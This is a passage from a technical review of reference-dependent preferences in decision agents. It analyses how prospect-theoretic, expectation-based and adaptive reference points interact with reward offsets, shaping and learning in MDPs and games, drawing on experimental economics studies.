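The two leading rules remained dominant when Baillon and colleagues changed the model, together describing 60 to 75 per cent of participants. The share of the third rule, which belongs to a family of expectation-based theories, was less stable. It fell to 10 per cent when the researchers left probability weighting out of the models that give each lottery its own reference.

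Earlier research on medical decisions also supports the higher-minimum rule. When people thought aloud about a choice between a certain lifespan and a gamble, they most often spoke of the years they could gain or lose relative to the certain option.

All payoffs in the experiment were positive, so people who used the status quo as their reference point never faced a loss, and their choices can't be used to measure their loss aversion. Participants also gave the same answer only 69 per cent of the time when they faced five of the questions again. Baillon and colleagues regard this rate as normal for such experiments, but it makes any one person's rule harder to identify.

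In an MDP, the natural counterpart of the higher-minimum rule is the highest return that some policy can guarantee. In the two-option example, this is 2. Bad options that the agent can avoid don't affect it, so adding a third option that always returns −3 would not change it. It also rises with an offset. An agent that followed this rule would therefore keep its choice after an offset, whereas people who judge payoffs from the status quo might change theirs.

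### A value fitted to human data

A designer can estimate x₀ from people's choices instead of assuming a rule. Lepel and Barakat write that designers typically learn the reference point from data and tune it to the individual. A designer who does this assumes that the data can identify the reference point and that it stays the same when the task changes.

Choosing a reference point is difficult because many of them fit the same choices. Someone who takes the certain 2 over the gamble could have any reference point between about −1.5 and 2.6, if the other parameters are standard. If one designer chooses 0 and another chooses 2, their agents make the same original choice. After an offset of −2, the first agent still takes the certain option, but the second gambles because it values the gamble at −3.04 and the certain option at −4.14. Choices at several payoff levels would help distinguish the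 two reference points.

The reference point also affects the estimate of loss aversion. Among the people whom Baillon and colleagues could assign to one rule with reasonable confidence, the median λ ranged from 0.50 for those who used the lower maximum to 2.44 for those who used expected values. A λ of 0.50 means that gains count twice as much as losses. With x₀ = 2 and otherwise standard parameters, an agent with that λ takes the gamble, while one with the usual λ of 2.25 takes the certain 2. A designer who takes λ from one study and x₀ from another may therefore combine values that don't describe any real person.

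Even a good estimate of a person's reference point may not apply to a new set of options. In the Moldovan experiment, every rule except the status quo gave different reference points for different choices. For people who follow such a rule, a reference point fitted to one set of options is wrong for the next, so the designer would do better to estimate the rule.

### Whether ordinary optimisation supplies a reference point

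Designers would not have to choose x₀ if a reference point emerged from the task itself. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) comes close to this idea. Its agent maximises ordinary expected discounted reward, but the agent's resources can fall to a catastrophic level from which it never recovers.

In the main example, a safe action adds 1 to the agent's resources. A risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise removes 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The agent still plays safe whenever it is within 30 of catastrophe, because a single loss could ruin it. The value of its position, plotted against its resources, curves upwards below 30 and flattens out above, much like a prospect-theoretic value function. Far from catastrophe, losing 30 lowers this value 2.23 times as much as winning 24 raises it. If the risky gain and loss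 were the same size, the ratio would still be 2.14.

The agent does not behave as if the bend at 30 were a reference point, though the bend looks like one. Prospect theory usually predicts gambling below the reference point and caution above it, and this agent does the reverse. It gambles near catastrophe only in a different environment, where both actions shrink its resources on average and a lucky win is the best way to postpone ruin. The position of the bend depends on the size of the risky loss. An offset would not change the agent's behaviour, because the agent maximises expected reward. Chen states that reference dependence lies outside the model, so the designer still has to choose x₀.

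People who face possible ruin may avoid losses because ruin would deprive them of later gains, even if they have no special dislike of losses. A designer who fits a CPT agent to these people's choices may attribute their caution to the loss-aversion parameter λ. If the agent is then trained in an environment with the same danger, its objective will include that danger twice, once through the rewards lost after a catastrophe and again through loss aversion.

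## Reference points set by expectations

A designer can let the reference point x₀ depend on what the agent expects to receive, instead of fixing it. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) proposed this as a theory of human choice in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*. They argue that an employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 experiences a loss, regardless of their previous salary. A year later, they applied the theory to risky choices in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*.

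Under this theory, an offset that the agent expects does not affect its choices. But the rewards may no longer determine a single best policy, and in one version of the theory, an agent refuses a free chance of a reward.

### Comparing an outcome with everything expected

The score of an outcome x has two parts. One is ordinary utility, m(x), which depends only on the outcome itself. The other is gain-loss utility, which compares the outcome with every outcome the agent thought possible, weighted by its probability. Someone who expected an even chance of 0 or 100 and receives 50 has a gain relative to the 0 and a loss relative to the 100. If X is the return of a policy and R is an independent draw from the returns the agent expected, the policy's score is

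U(X | R) = E[m(X)] + E[μ(m(X) − m(R))].

In the simplest version, μ(z) is ηz for a gain and ηλz for a loss, where η is the weight of gain-loss utility relative to ordinary utility. Kőszegi and Rabin take ordinary utility to be linear for modest stakes. With m(x) = x, the first term is the expected return. The examples below use this version with η = 1 and λ = 2.25 unless stated otherwise.

The theory leaves out probability weighting, and Kőszegi and Rabin accept that it therefore mispredicts some choices, such as insurance against rare losses. It is related to CPT but differs from it in more than the formula for x₀.

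The table applies it to the choice between a certain 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0.

| What the agent expected | Score of the certain 2 | Score of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| The certain 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| The gamble | −0.38 | 0.94 |

If an agent expects the certain 2 but gambles, it gets 2.5 on average. Relative to the expected 2, an even chance of gaining 3 adds 1.5 and an even chance of losing 2 subtracts 2.25, for a total of 1.75. If the agent expects the gamble but takes the certain 2, its reward is 2 above one of the gamble's two equally likely outcomes and 3 below the other, so the total is 2 + 1 − 3.38 = −0.38.

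### Expectations that confirm themselves

To complete the theory, one has to say where expectations come from. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people correctly predict both their circumstances and their own choices. A policy with return X is a personal equilibrium if, for the return Y of every other available policy,

U(X | X) ≥ U(Y | X).

In words, an agent that expects to follow the policy has no reason to deviate from it. U(X | X) compares two independent draws from the same distribution, so a risky policy produces gains and losses even when the agent expected exactly that risk.

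Both options in the table are personal equilibria. An agent that expects to play safe prefers to play safe (2 against 1.75), and one that expects to gamble prefers to gamble (0.94 against −0.38). Two agents with identical rewards and parameters can therefore behave differently permanently because they started with different expectations. Both options remain equilibria for any certain amount between about 1.90 and 2.50.

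Kőszegi and Rabin show the same thing with a shopper who values a pair of shoes at 1 and evaluates shoes and money separately. With the parameters above, buying and not buying are both equilibria at any price from about 0.62 to 1.63, even though nothing is uncertain. A shopper who expected to get the shoes counts going without them as a loss, while one who expected to keep the money counts the price as a loss. Under certainty, an agent with a single reward total would not have this problem, because more reward is always better, but an agent that scored several kinds of reward separately could.

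Kőszegi and Rabin give two rules for choosing one policy. A preferred personal equilibrium is the personal equilibrium with the highest U(X | X). It suits decisions that people foresee but make only shortly before the outcome, when their expectations are already fixed. A choice-acclimating personal equilibrium is the policy with the highest U(X | X) among all available policies, whether or not the agent would stick to it under fixed expectations. It suits commitments made long before the outcome, such as most insurance, because people's expectations have time to adjust to the choice. In the table, the agent chooses the certain 2 under both rules, because its U(X | X) is 2 and the gamble's is 0.94.

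The two rules lead to different choices if the certain amount is 1.5. An agent that expected 1.5 would value the gamble at 2.56 and switch to it, so the gamble is the only personal equilibrium. The choice-acclimating agent takes the 1.5.

### Why an expected offset cancels

Suppose the designer adds b to every return and the agent knows it. Both X and R then rise by b. With m(x) = x, the difference between them stays the same:

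(X + b) − (R + b) = X − R.

Gain-loss utility is therefore unchanged, and ordinary utility rises by b, so

U(X + b | R + b) = U(X | R) + b.

Each rule compares scores of this kind, and the offset adds b to both sides of every comparison, so the personal equilibria, the preferred personal equilibrium and the choice-acclimating policy do not change. Kőszegi and Rabin use this step in one of their proofs, remarking that a constant amount of wealth "just shifts both sides". The argument does not depend on the shape of the gain-loss function μ, so it also holds for a μ with diminishing sensitivity.

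A reward offset b can change the ranking when ordinary utility m is curved, because m(X + b) − m(R + b) then usually differs from m(X) − m(R). One exception is m(x) = −e^(−ax) with a gain-loss function made of two straight lines. The offset then multiplies every score by e^(−ab), which leaves the ranking unchanged, as with plain exponential utility.

For a fixed start state, potential-based shaping with terminal potentials of zero subtracts Φ(s₀) from every return. An agent that expects the shaped returns ranks policies as it would without shaping, so the designer does not have to correct the reference point. The ranking is also unchanged for an agent that replans midway, provided that its expectations cover the same remaining rewards as the outcome it scores. In the example where the potential is 3 at Middle, the choice-acclimating scores of the two options both fall by 3, from 2 and 0.94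 to −1 and −2.06, so the agent still chooses the safe option.

The choice-acclimating score can also serve as the one-step score ρ in a recursive objective. Because the score is translation equivariant, shaping with any potential is safe under that objective when the task has a fixed number of steps. For tasks that never end, the earlier proof also requires that ρ never fall when outcomes improve. The choice-acclimating score does not meet this requirement when η = 1 and λ = 2.25.

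Scoring each reward against its own expectation is less robust. *Reference-dependent asset pricing with a stochastic consumption-dividend ratio* (De Gennaro Aquino, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a many-period version in which an investor compares consumption with what they expected one period earlier. In the four-state example, applying this rule to rewards fails in the same way as applying conditional value at risk to each reward separately. A potential of 5 at Good lowers the gamble's choice-acclimating score from 2.5 to 0.94, so the agent switches to the certain 2.

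De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues also study an investor who counts news about future consumption as a gain or loss when it arrives. In their simulations, the ratio of share prices to dividends was realistic only when the investor cared about such news. With full weight on such news, the gamble scores 0.94 with or without that shaping. A potential of 8 would still lower the score to −0.94, because Good would then bring a surprise gain of 8 together with news of a later loss of 3.

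### Offsets the agent did not expect

The offset cancels only if expectations move with the rewards. Suppose an agent has learned to expect the certain 2, and the designer then subtracts 5 from every return without warning. The certain option now gives −3 and the gamble gives 0 or −5 with equal probability, but the agent still compares each outcome with the 2 it expected. The certain option scores −14.25 and the gamble −12.63, so the agent chooses the gamble.

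The agent can keep gambling after the surprise has passed. Once it has come to expect the gamble, gambling is a personal equilibrium, so the agent has no reason to stop. Even if the designer removes the offset, the agent values the gamble at 7.5 and the certain 2 at 6.5 relative to its lowered expectations, so it continues to gamble. The offset has moved the agent from one equilibrium to the other without changing the set of equilibria. This can happen to an agent that does what is best given its current expectations. An agent that followed the preferred or the choice-acclimating rule would return to the certain 2 once its expectations had adjusted.

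Kőszegi and Rabin concede that their theory does not specify how long new beliefs take to become the reference point. It is also unclear when expectations begin to count. They contrast a shopper who has long thought about buying shoes with one who considers it only after seeing them in a shop. The first shopper compares the price with all the prices that seemed possible, while the second compares it only with the price on the label.

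When start states are random, whether shaping is safe depends on when the agent forms its expectations. In the earlier task with start states A and B, shaping adds 5 to returns from A and subtracts 5 from returns from B. If the agent forms its expectations after it has seen the start state, the shaping is an ordinary offset and cancels. If it forms them beforehand, it compares outcomes from A with outcomes from B, and the choice-acclimating scores are as follows.

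| Policy | Without shaping | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Safe from both | 2 | −1.13 |
| Gamble from A, safe from B | 1.08 | −1.42 |
| Safe from A, gamble from B | 1.08 | −1.11 |
| Gamble from both | 0.94 | −1.41 |

Shaping makes the agent prefer to gamble from B, though only by a tiny margin. Gambling raises the average of the worse group of episodes, which narrows the gap between the two groups. The gamble's extra risk also matters less because shaping has already created a large risk.

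That second effect is general. Kőszegi and Rabin calculate how much more than the average loss a person with about $1 million would pay to insure against an even chance of winning or losing $100. In their example with diminishing sensitivity, the figure is $48 if the person foresees the choice and faces no other risk. An unavoidable risk of up to $100 either way lowers it to about $9, and one of up to $1,000 lowers it to 56 cents. A designer who adds noise to an agent's returns may therefore make it less risk-averse, even if the noise is unrelated to the choice at hand.

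People's reference points also seem to depend on timing. *Framing, Expectations and Reference Points* (März, 2016) reports an experiment in which a simple change in how a decision was described altered the reference point by changing when participants first focused on the decision.

### Refusing a free ticket

Under the choice-acclimating rule, an agent may turn down a ticket that costs nothing and can only bring a reward. Let the ticket pay g with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its expected return is pg. With probability p(1 − p), the agent wins when the comparison draw is a losing ticket, which is a gain of g. With the same probability, it loses when the comparison draw is a winning ticket, which is a loss of g. The score is therefore

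pg + p(1 − p)ηg − p(1 − p)ηλg = pg[1 − (1 − p)η(λ − 1)].

Without the ticket, the agent is guaranteed 0, which scores 0, so it refuses the ticket if the bracket is negative. With η = 1 and λ = 2.25, this happens when (1 − p) × 1.25 is greater than 1, so the agent refuses any ticket with less than a 20 per cent chance of winning. The size of the prize does not affect this threshold. A 10 per cent chance of 100 scores −1.25, and the agent would give up a guaranteed reward of up to 1.25 to avoid the ticket.

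The ticket is never worse than nothing and sometimes better, so refusing it is a dominated choice. Formally, the ticket first-order stochastically dominates a certain 0, meaning that it is at least as likely to exceed any given level. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, prove that, with η = 1, the choice-acclimating rule respects dominance if and only if λ is between 0 and 2. The ticket illustrates the upper limit, because as p approaches zero the bracket approaches 1 − (λ − 1), which is negative once λ exceeds 2. They point out that many applications set λ at 2 or more.

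Kőszegi and Rabin knew of these choices and defend them as a description of people. A small chance of release may make a prisoner worse off, because it makes staying in prison harder to bear. In some experiments, people have also valued a risky option below its worst possible outcome. Even if this describes people well, it is a poor property for an artificial agent. If a designer adds an optional bonus that the agent reaches 10 per cent of the time, the bonus could drive the agent away from that part of the task.

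Masatlioglu and Raymond also explain why the choice-acclimating rule ignores offsets. For λ between 1 and 2, its choices are exactly those of an agent with no reference point that distorts the probability p of doing at least this well into

w(p) = (2 − λ)p + (λ − 1)p².

With linear ordinary utility, this is a distortion risk measure, so offsets don't change the agent's choices. Gains and losses appear in the formula but no longer affect behaviour. The distortion also differs from the one in CPT. With λ = 1.5, a 1 per cent chance of the best outcome gets a weight of about 0.005, whereas the standard CPT weight is 0.055. Masatlioglu and Raymond note that their curve, which always underweights the best outcomes, conflicts with much of the experimental literature.

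If a designer instead drops ordinary utility and scores only gains and losses, as CPT does, the choice-acclimating rule gives absurd results. An even chance of 10 or 11 scores 0.25 − 0.25 × 2.25 = −0.31, because the loss from getting 10 when the agent might have had 11 outweighs the corresponding gain. The agent therefore prefers a certain 0, which scores 0. It is also indifferent between a certain 0 and a certain 1,000, since neither can differ from what it expected.

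### Possible repairs

The simplest repair is a smaller gain-loss weight. The agent accepts every free ticket if η(λ − 1) is at most 1, which for λ = 2.25 means an η of 0.8 or less. The cost is weaker loss aversion. Since ordinary utility also counts, the agent weighs a loss relative to an equal gain by

(1 + ηλ)/(1 + η),

which is only 1.63 for η = 1 and λ = 2.25. If η(λ − 1) is at most 1, this ratio is always below 2. No choice-acclimating agent of this kind can both count losses twice as heavily as gains and accept every free ticket. To reproduce the usual ratio of 2.25 with η = 1, a designer would need a λ of 3.5, and the agent would then refuse any ticket with less than a 60 per cent chance of winning.

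A smaller weight does not remove multiple equilibria either. With η = 0.5, choosing the certain 2 is no longer an equilibrium, but both options are equilibria when the certain amount is between 2.07 and 2.50. This range shrinks as η falls and disappears only at η = 0, when the agent maximises expected return.

The preferred personal equilibrium avoids dominated choices at any gain-loss weight. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that a dominated option can never be a personal equilibrium, and an agent that expects nothing sees the free ticket as a pure gain and takes it. Unlike the choice-acclimating agent, however, this agent can end up with a lower score because it was offered an option. It scores −1.25 after taking the ticket with a 10 per cent chance of 100, but would have scored 0 without the offer. The rule is also hard to implement because the agent has to find all the equilibria and compare them,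 whereas a learning algorithm that improves its policy against current expectations can stop at the first equilibrium it reaches.

A third idea is to replace the expected distribution with its mean, as in the 1980s models of disappointment by Bell and by Loomes and Sugden, which Masatlioglu and Raymond describe. The mean is easy to estimate, and it rises with an expected offset. But for a policy with only two possible returns, the choice-acclimating score is the same as before, so the agent refuses the same free tickets. The two-option example also still has both equilibria. An agent that expects the gamble has a reference point of 2.5, relative to which the gamble scores 0.94 and the certain 2 scores 0.88.

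Gul's model of disappointment aversion, which Masatlioglu and Raymond also discuss, uses the certainty equivalent of the chosen option as the reference point. With linear utility, the value of an option is the amount c at which weighted gains and losses balance. For the gamble,

0.5 × (5 − c) = 0.5 × 2.25 × c,

so c is about 1.54. A free ticket always has a positive c, so the agent never refuses one, and an offset raises c by exactly b. Each option has a single value that does not depend on prior expectations, which also removes the multiple equilibria. This is the balance that Shen and colleagues' transformed prediction errors reach, with a gain-loss function made of two straight lines.

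For a designer who mainly wants stable behaviour, this looks like the best of the repairs. But Kőszegi and Rabin wanted to explain why people seem more willing to keep a risk they expected than to take on the same risk as a surprise, and this repair leaves that effect out. They cite experiments in which people were less averse to risk when selling a lottery they owned than when buying it.

### Do people's expectations set their reference points?

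Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2011), in *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, tested the theory by paying people for a tedious counting task that they could stop at any time. Each person had an even chance of receiving either their accumulated earnings or a fixed payment of 3 euros in one group and 7 euros in the other. Under the theory, people dislike a gap between the two amounts because they compare the amount they receive with the one they could have received. With η = 1, λ = 2.25 and the choice-acclimating rule, an extra euro of earnings adds 0.81 to the score below the fixed payment and only 0.19 above it. People with the higher fixed payment should therefore work longer, whereas an agent that maximised expected earnings minus effort would ignore the fixed payment. In the experiment, people with the higher fixed payment did work longer.

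Later work with the same kind of task weakened the evidence for this result. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with a substantially larger sample and found only weak support for it. Gneezy, Goette and colleagues varied expectations in another effort experiment in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence* (2017). The theory predicts that effort moves in one direction as expectations rise, but they found substantial reversals.

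Experiments with goods have been less favourable still. In the endowment effect, people who receive a mug are reluctant to exchange it for something of similar value. Heffetz and List, in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, tested whether expectations alone could produce this reluctance. They treated a mug and a pen identically except for the probability with which participants expected to own each, and found no sign of the effect, although the theory predicts a large one. If both goods are worth 1 and someone expects the mug with probability q and the pen otherwise, the mug's predicted advantage is η(λ − 1)(2q − 1). With q = 0.9 and the parameters used here, that equals the full value of a mug.

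Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, used a lottery to create expectations and found that it had no effect on how much participants valued a good. In Kőszegi and Rabin's shopping model, someone who thought they had a 10 per cent chance of getting a good for free, but then has to pay, would pay up to 0.65 times its value, compared with 0.96 times if they had thought the chance was 90 per cent. An effect of that size should be visible in a reasonably large experiment, though expectations created minutes earlier may not have had time to change participants' reference points.

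A possible defence is that averages hide opposite reactions among different people. The mug's advantage changes sign if λ is below 1, so people who weigh gains more than losses should respond to expectations in the opposite direction. Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, argue that earlier tests were confounded because they ignored such differences. The argument is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to use in an artificial agent, because a designer would have to measure each person's attitude to losses before knowing in which direction expectations should change the agent's behaviour.

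Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. In the television game *Deal or No Deal*, contestants own a case with an unknown prize and can sell it to a bank for a guaranteed amount. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study by Post and colleagues, which found that contestants rejected better offers after several rounds of bad news. This is consistent with contestants still comparing the offers with what they had expected earlier. It does not show whether they used a whole distribution or a single number based on their earlier prospects, since either could have this effect. In Baillon and colleagues' experiment, only about a fifth of participants seemed to use a whole lottery as their reference.

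The evidence gives a designer little reason to accept the drawbacks of the full theory for the sake of realism. The main reason to use an expectation-based reference in an artificial agent is its invariance, and the certainty-equivalent version is also invariant but avoids the free-ticket problem.

### A reference point chosen by optimisation

Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, sets the reference point without any equilibrium of expectations. The theory splits the possible outcomes at a candidate reference point, applies one utility function to the gains and another to the losses, and picks the candidate that maximises the gain part minus the loss part divided by λ. At the best interior reference point, for a loss-side outcome y and a gain-side outcome z,

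λ = v_ℓ′(y)/v_g′(z),

the slope of the loss function at y divided by the slope of the gain function at z. The designer does not choose λ separately, because it follows from the two functions and the range of outcomes. It also has an unusual role. Since the theory divides the loss part by λ, a larger λ means a smaller penalty for losses, and the penalty shrinks as outcomes spread further apart.

This theory avoids self-confirming expectations, but offsets no longer cancel. Suppose both functions have a slope of 1/√x over the relevant range. For outcomes of 1 and 4, λ is √4 = 2. Adding 5 to each outcome gives 6 and 9, and λ falls to about 1.22, so the weight on losses rises from 0.5 to 0.82. A designer using this theory would not have to choose a reference point or a loss aversion coefficient, but would still have to decide where the reward scale starts.

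## Reference points that adapt to experience

People get used to what they have, and a designer can build the same habit into an agent by letting the reference point follow past rewards. The simplest rule is a running average. After each reward r, the agent replaces its reference point x by

κx + (1 − κ)r,

where κ, the retention rate, lies between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.95, the new reference point is 95 per cent of the old one plus 5 per cent of the latest reward. An agent that scores whole episodes can apply the same rule to returns and update once per episode. This agent only looks backwards, so it does not need the self-confirming predictions that equilibrium expectations require.

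### How an offset fades

Suppose the designer adds c to every reward and the agent behaves as before. After n updates the reference point has risen by c(1 − κⁿ), so c·κⁿ of the increase still counts as a gain. With κ = 0.95, this is about half of c after 14 updates, a tenth after 45 and a hundredth after 90.

A reward offset can change the agent's behaviour before its effect fades. Suppose an agent chooses once per episode between a certain 2 and an even chance of 5 or 0, and scores each return against the running average of earlier returns. It has been taking the certain 2, so its reference point is 2. The designer then subtracts 5 from every return. With the standard parameters, the certain option becomes a loss of 5, which scores −9.27, and the gamble becomes an even chance of losing 2 or 7, which scores −7.92, so the agent starts to gamble.

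While the agent gambles, its reference point drifts towards the gamble's new average of −2.5. Once the reference point falls below about −2.4, the certain option is better again. This would take 70 episodes if the reference point followed its average path, but it usually takes fewer because a run of bad luck lowers the reference point faster. From then on the agent takes the certain option, and its reference point settles at −3. With a reference point fixed at zero, the same offset would have made the agent gamble permanently.

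Potential-based shaping with a fixed start state and terminal potentials of zero adds the same amount to every return, so for this agent its effect fades in the same way. The effect does not fade for an agent that scores each reward separately, because shaping terms vary from step to step and an average does not cancel them out. On the route with no rewards, shaping adds 4 on one step and subtracts 4 on the next. The first step raises the reference point to 0.2, so the second counts as a loss of 4.2. The total is −4.57, slightly worse than −4.23 with a fixed reference point.

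### What the agent comes to prefer

As the reference point adapts, the effect of a reward offset fades, but so does the value of steady success. If the agent receives 3 at every step, its reference point approaches 3 and the value it assigns to each reward approaches zero. The table compares three reward sequences that each total 12. The agent scores each reward against its running average and adds up the scores. The reference point starts at 0, the value function is the standard one, and κ is 0.5 to keep the sequences short.

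| Rewards | Reference point before each | Gain or loss | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 1.5, 2.25, 2.63 | 3, 1.5, 0.75, 0.38 | 5.26 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 0, 1, 2.5 | 0, 2, 3, 3.5 | 7.48 |
| 6, 4, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 3.5, 2.75 | 6, 1, −1.5, −2.75 | −2.86 |

An agent that maximised undiscounted reward would be indifferent between the three sequences. This agent prefers the rising sequence and gives the falling one a negative score, although none of the rewards in it are negative.

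Loss aversion makes the falling sequence look especially bad, but the preference for rising rewards does not depend on it. Rearranging the update rule gives

r − x = (new x − old x)/(1 − κ).

Each gain or loss is thus proportional to the movement of the reference point that it causes. With a linear value function, a λ of 1 and no discounting, an episode's score is the net rise of the reference point divided by 1 − κ. With κ = 0.95, an agent that starts with a reference point of zero and receives 1 per step can never score more than 20, however long the episode lasts. The order of the rewards matters because the final reference point is an average that gives most weight to the latest ones. A reward 14 steps before the end counts about half as much as one on the last step.

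The end of the episode causes this effect. In a discounted task that never ends, each reward counts once when it arrives and then slightly lowers all later scores. Together, these contributions multiply the reward's usual weight by (1 − γ)/(1 − γκ), which is about 0.17 when γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95. Because this factor is the same for every reward, a linear agent without loss aversion ranks policies in such a task exactly as it would without a reference point.

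### Keeping the reference point low

With loss aversion, an agent can do better by refusing a reward. Suppose κ = 0.95, the same reward arrives at every step, and the reference point has settled at that level. The agent is then offered a single bonus of 4. Taking it gives a gain of 4 but raises the reference point by 0.2, so the usual reward falls short by 0.2 at the next step, 0.19 at the one after, and so on. Without discounting, these shortfalls add up to 4. With a linear value function and λ = 2.25, the bonus is therefore worth 4 − 9 = −5, and the agent does better to refuse it. With γ = 0.99 the bonus is still worth −3.5, and an agent would accept it only if γ were below about 0.94.

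Adding a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone could therefore lead a far-sighted agent to avoid the milestone. A short-sighted agent, which takes its reference point as given at each choice, would accept the bonus and experience the losses afterwards.

One way to remove much of this incentive is to count movements of the reference point as gains and losses. Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2006) use this approach in *Reference Point Adaptation* to work out an investor's best reference point. In their example, the investor bought a share at $20, and it now stands at $26 and will next be worth $30 or $22 with equal probability. Raising the reference point to R counts as an immediate gain of R − 20, and the investor then judges the final price against R. With the standard value function, the best R is $22, the lower of the two possible prices. If the share has instead fallen to $14 and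 will next be worth $18 or $10, the best choice is to leave the reference point at $20, because lowering it would make the later price look better but would count as an immediate loss. With a linear value function and λ = 1, the two effects cancel, so the investor gains nothing by moving the reference point.

### Why the reference point belongs in the state

The state of an MDP should contain everything relevant to future rewards. When an agent's reference point adapts, the state of the environment alone does not meet this requirement. A reward of 2 is a gain when the reference point is 0 and a loss when it is 3. In the two-option example, the agent should take the certain 2 when its reference point is 0 and gamble when it is 3. A policy that depends only on being at Start cannot do both, and any value the agent learns for Start will mix the two cases in proportions that change as the reference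 point moves.

Adding the reference point to the state solves the problem, because the next reference point depends only on the current one and the next reward. An agent that scores each reward separately then has an ordinary Bellman equation over pairs of environment state and reference point. An agent that scores the whole return may also need its accumulated reward, which is a different quantity. The state space becomes larger, since the reference point can take any value in a range, but the agent now has the information it needs to plan around its own reference point. The agent that refuses the bonus is maximising its objective correctly.

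### How people's reference points move

Arkes and colleagues tried to measure adaptation directly. They asked finance students to imagine a share bought at $30 that had risen to $36 a month later, and then asked what price today would make them just as happy as that rise. If the reference point had stayed at $30, the answer would be $36. The average was $40.24, which implies that the reference point had risen by $4.24. Other students imagined a fall to $24, and their answers implied that the reference point had dropped by only $2.51. These shifts correspond to retention rates of about 0.29 after a gain and 0.58 after a loss.

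In a second experiment, 100 students traded for real money and stated the lowest price at which they would sell a share that had risen from $20 to $26 or fallen from $20 to $14. The estimated adaptation was $5.75 after the gain and $5.13 after the loss. The asymmetry appeared again but was much smaller, and its direction is better supported than its size because the estimates depend on a doubtful assumption. To solve for the reference point, the researchers set the exponent of the value function at 0.2 instead of the usual 0.88, because some answers had no solution at higher exponents. When students sold the share after the gain and then bought it back, the estimated reference point moved by $6.10, which is more than the $6 change in price and so impossible for a running average.

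A designer could imitate it with two retention rates, a lower one for rewards above the reference point. An offset still fades, though a cut in rewards takes longer to fade than a rise. The reference point also no longer settles at the average reward. If the agent keeps taking the gamble of 5 or 0, and its reference point moves up and down at rates in the ratio 4.24 to 2.51, it settles around

5 × 4.24/(4.24 + 2.51) = 3.1,

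not 2.5. The difference matters, because the agent prefers to gamble whenever its reference point is between about 2.6 and 5. With equal rates an agent that has started gambling drifts back to the certain 2. With unequal rates it goes on until an unusually long losing streak pulls the reference point down. In the extreme case the reference point only ever rises, so that it equals the best result so far. Arkes and colleagues cite an earlier trading experiment by Gneezy in which the past peak price did best at explaining when people sold.

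### Agents that learn from relative rewards

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether comparing rewards with expectations and aspirations could help a learner. Their Q-learning agents learned from a mixture of three quantities: the reward itself, the reward minus the agent's current estimate Q(s, a), and the reward minus an aspiration level. The designer set the aspiration level, usually as a fixed number, so it was not a running average. The researchers searched for the mixture that led to the most actual reward.

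In a small grid with food in one corner, agents that learned only from how the reward compared with an aspiration level collected 2,097 units of reward in 2,500 steps, while agents that learned from the reward alone collected 1,322. When the lifetime was 5,000 steps and the food moved every 1,250, the totals were 2,669 and 840. Adding the comparison with expectations raised the higher total to 2,846.

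These gains come from faster learning. A fixed aspiration level subtracts the same amount from every reward, and in a task that never ends, this offset does not change the best policy. It makes every place without food slightly unpleasant, so the agent moves on to places it has not tried. For a fixed aspiration level A in an endless task, the update rule implies that the agent makes the same choices as an ordinary Q-learner whose estimates all start A/(1 − γ) higher, or 90 higher when A = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. This case is an exception to the report by Dubey and colleagues that comparison cannot be reduced to starting the agent with optimistic estimates.

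The comparison with expectations changes which policy is best. If it has weight h in the mixture, the agent's estimates converge, apart from a change of scale, to those of an ordinary agent with discount factor γ/(1 + h), so the agent becomes more short-sighted. In the four-state example with γ = 1, the gamble's reward arrives one step later than the safe option's, and any h above 0.25 makes the agent choose the safe option.

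Dubey and colleagues treat the relative reward as a rough measure of the agent's happiness, and it often diverged from performance. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 gets a positive relative reward for standing on empty ground and will probably never find the food. When agents chose among ten options whose payoffs drifted constantly, the one that raised its aspiration level at every step earned the most actual reward, but its relative reward kept falling. Dubey and colleagues did not study agents that control their own aspiration level. Such an agent could increase its relative reward by lowering the level, and would then have no incentive from the relative reward to look for food.

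### An adaptive reference in two-player games

The largest test of adaptive references is *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics*, which had agents play seven two-player games with two actions per player. The games include the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and coordination games such as stag hunt. An "AI" agent learned to maximise average reward. A "learning human" learned values in a similar way but applied CPT to them when choosing an action. An "aware human" was given the payoffs, did not learn, and picked the action with the best prospect-theoretic value, assuming its opponent would reply optimally.

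The results cover three reference rules: a running average of the agent's own payoffs, a running average of the opponent's payoffs, and a value computed from what the agent expected from its actions. Both averages had a retention rate of 0.95. Each run lasted 50,000 steps and started with a reference point of 0. The agents either had no memory of earlier rounds or could respond to the last two.

In the prisoner's dilemma without memory, nearly all pairs settled on mutual defection. The exception was a learning human that faced an aware human and used the opponent's payoffs as its reference point, which cooperated about 10 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't explain this, but loss aversion is an unlikely cause. The opponent always defected, so the learning human was choosing between two practically certain results, and an increasing value function cannot reverse their order. Random exploration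 had fallen to about 3 per cent by then, which would produce cooperation in only 1 or 2 per cent of rounds. A more likely cause is the tie rule, which made the agent choose almost at random whenever the scores of its two actions differed by less than 0.1. Near-ties in somewhat under a fifth of rounds would be enough to explain the remaining cooperation.

The reference rule made a clearer difference in stag hunt. Two players who hunt the stag together get 3 each, and two who both hunt hare get 1 each. Without memory, pairs of learning humans hunted the stag under both running averages, but under the rule based on expected values they chose each action about half the time.

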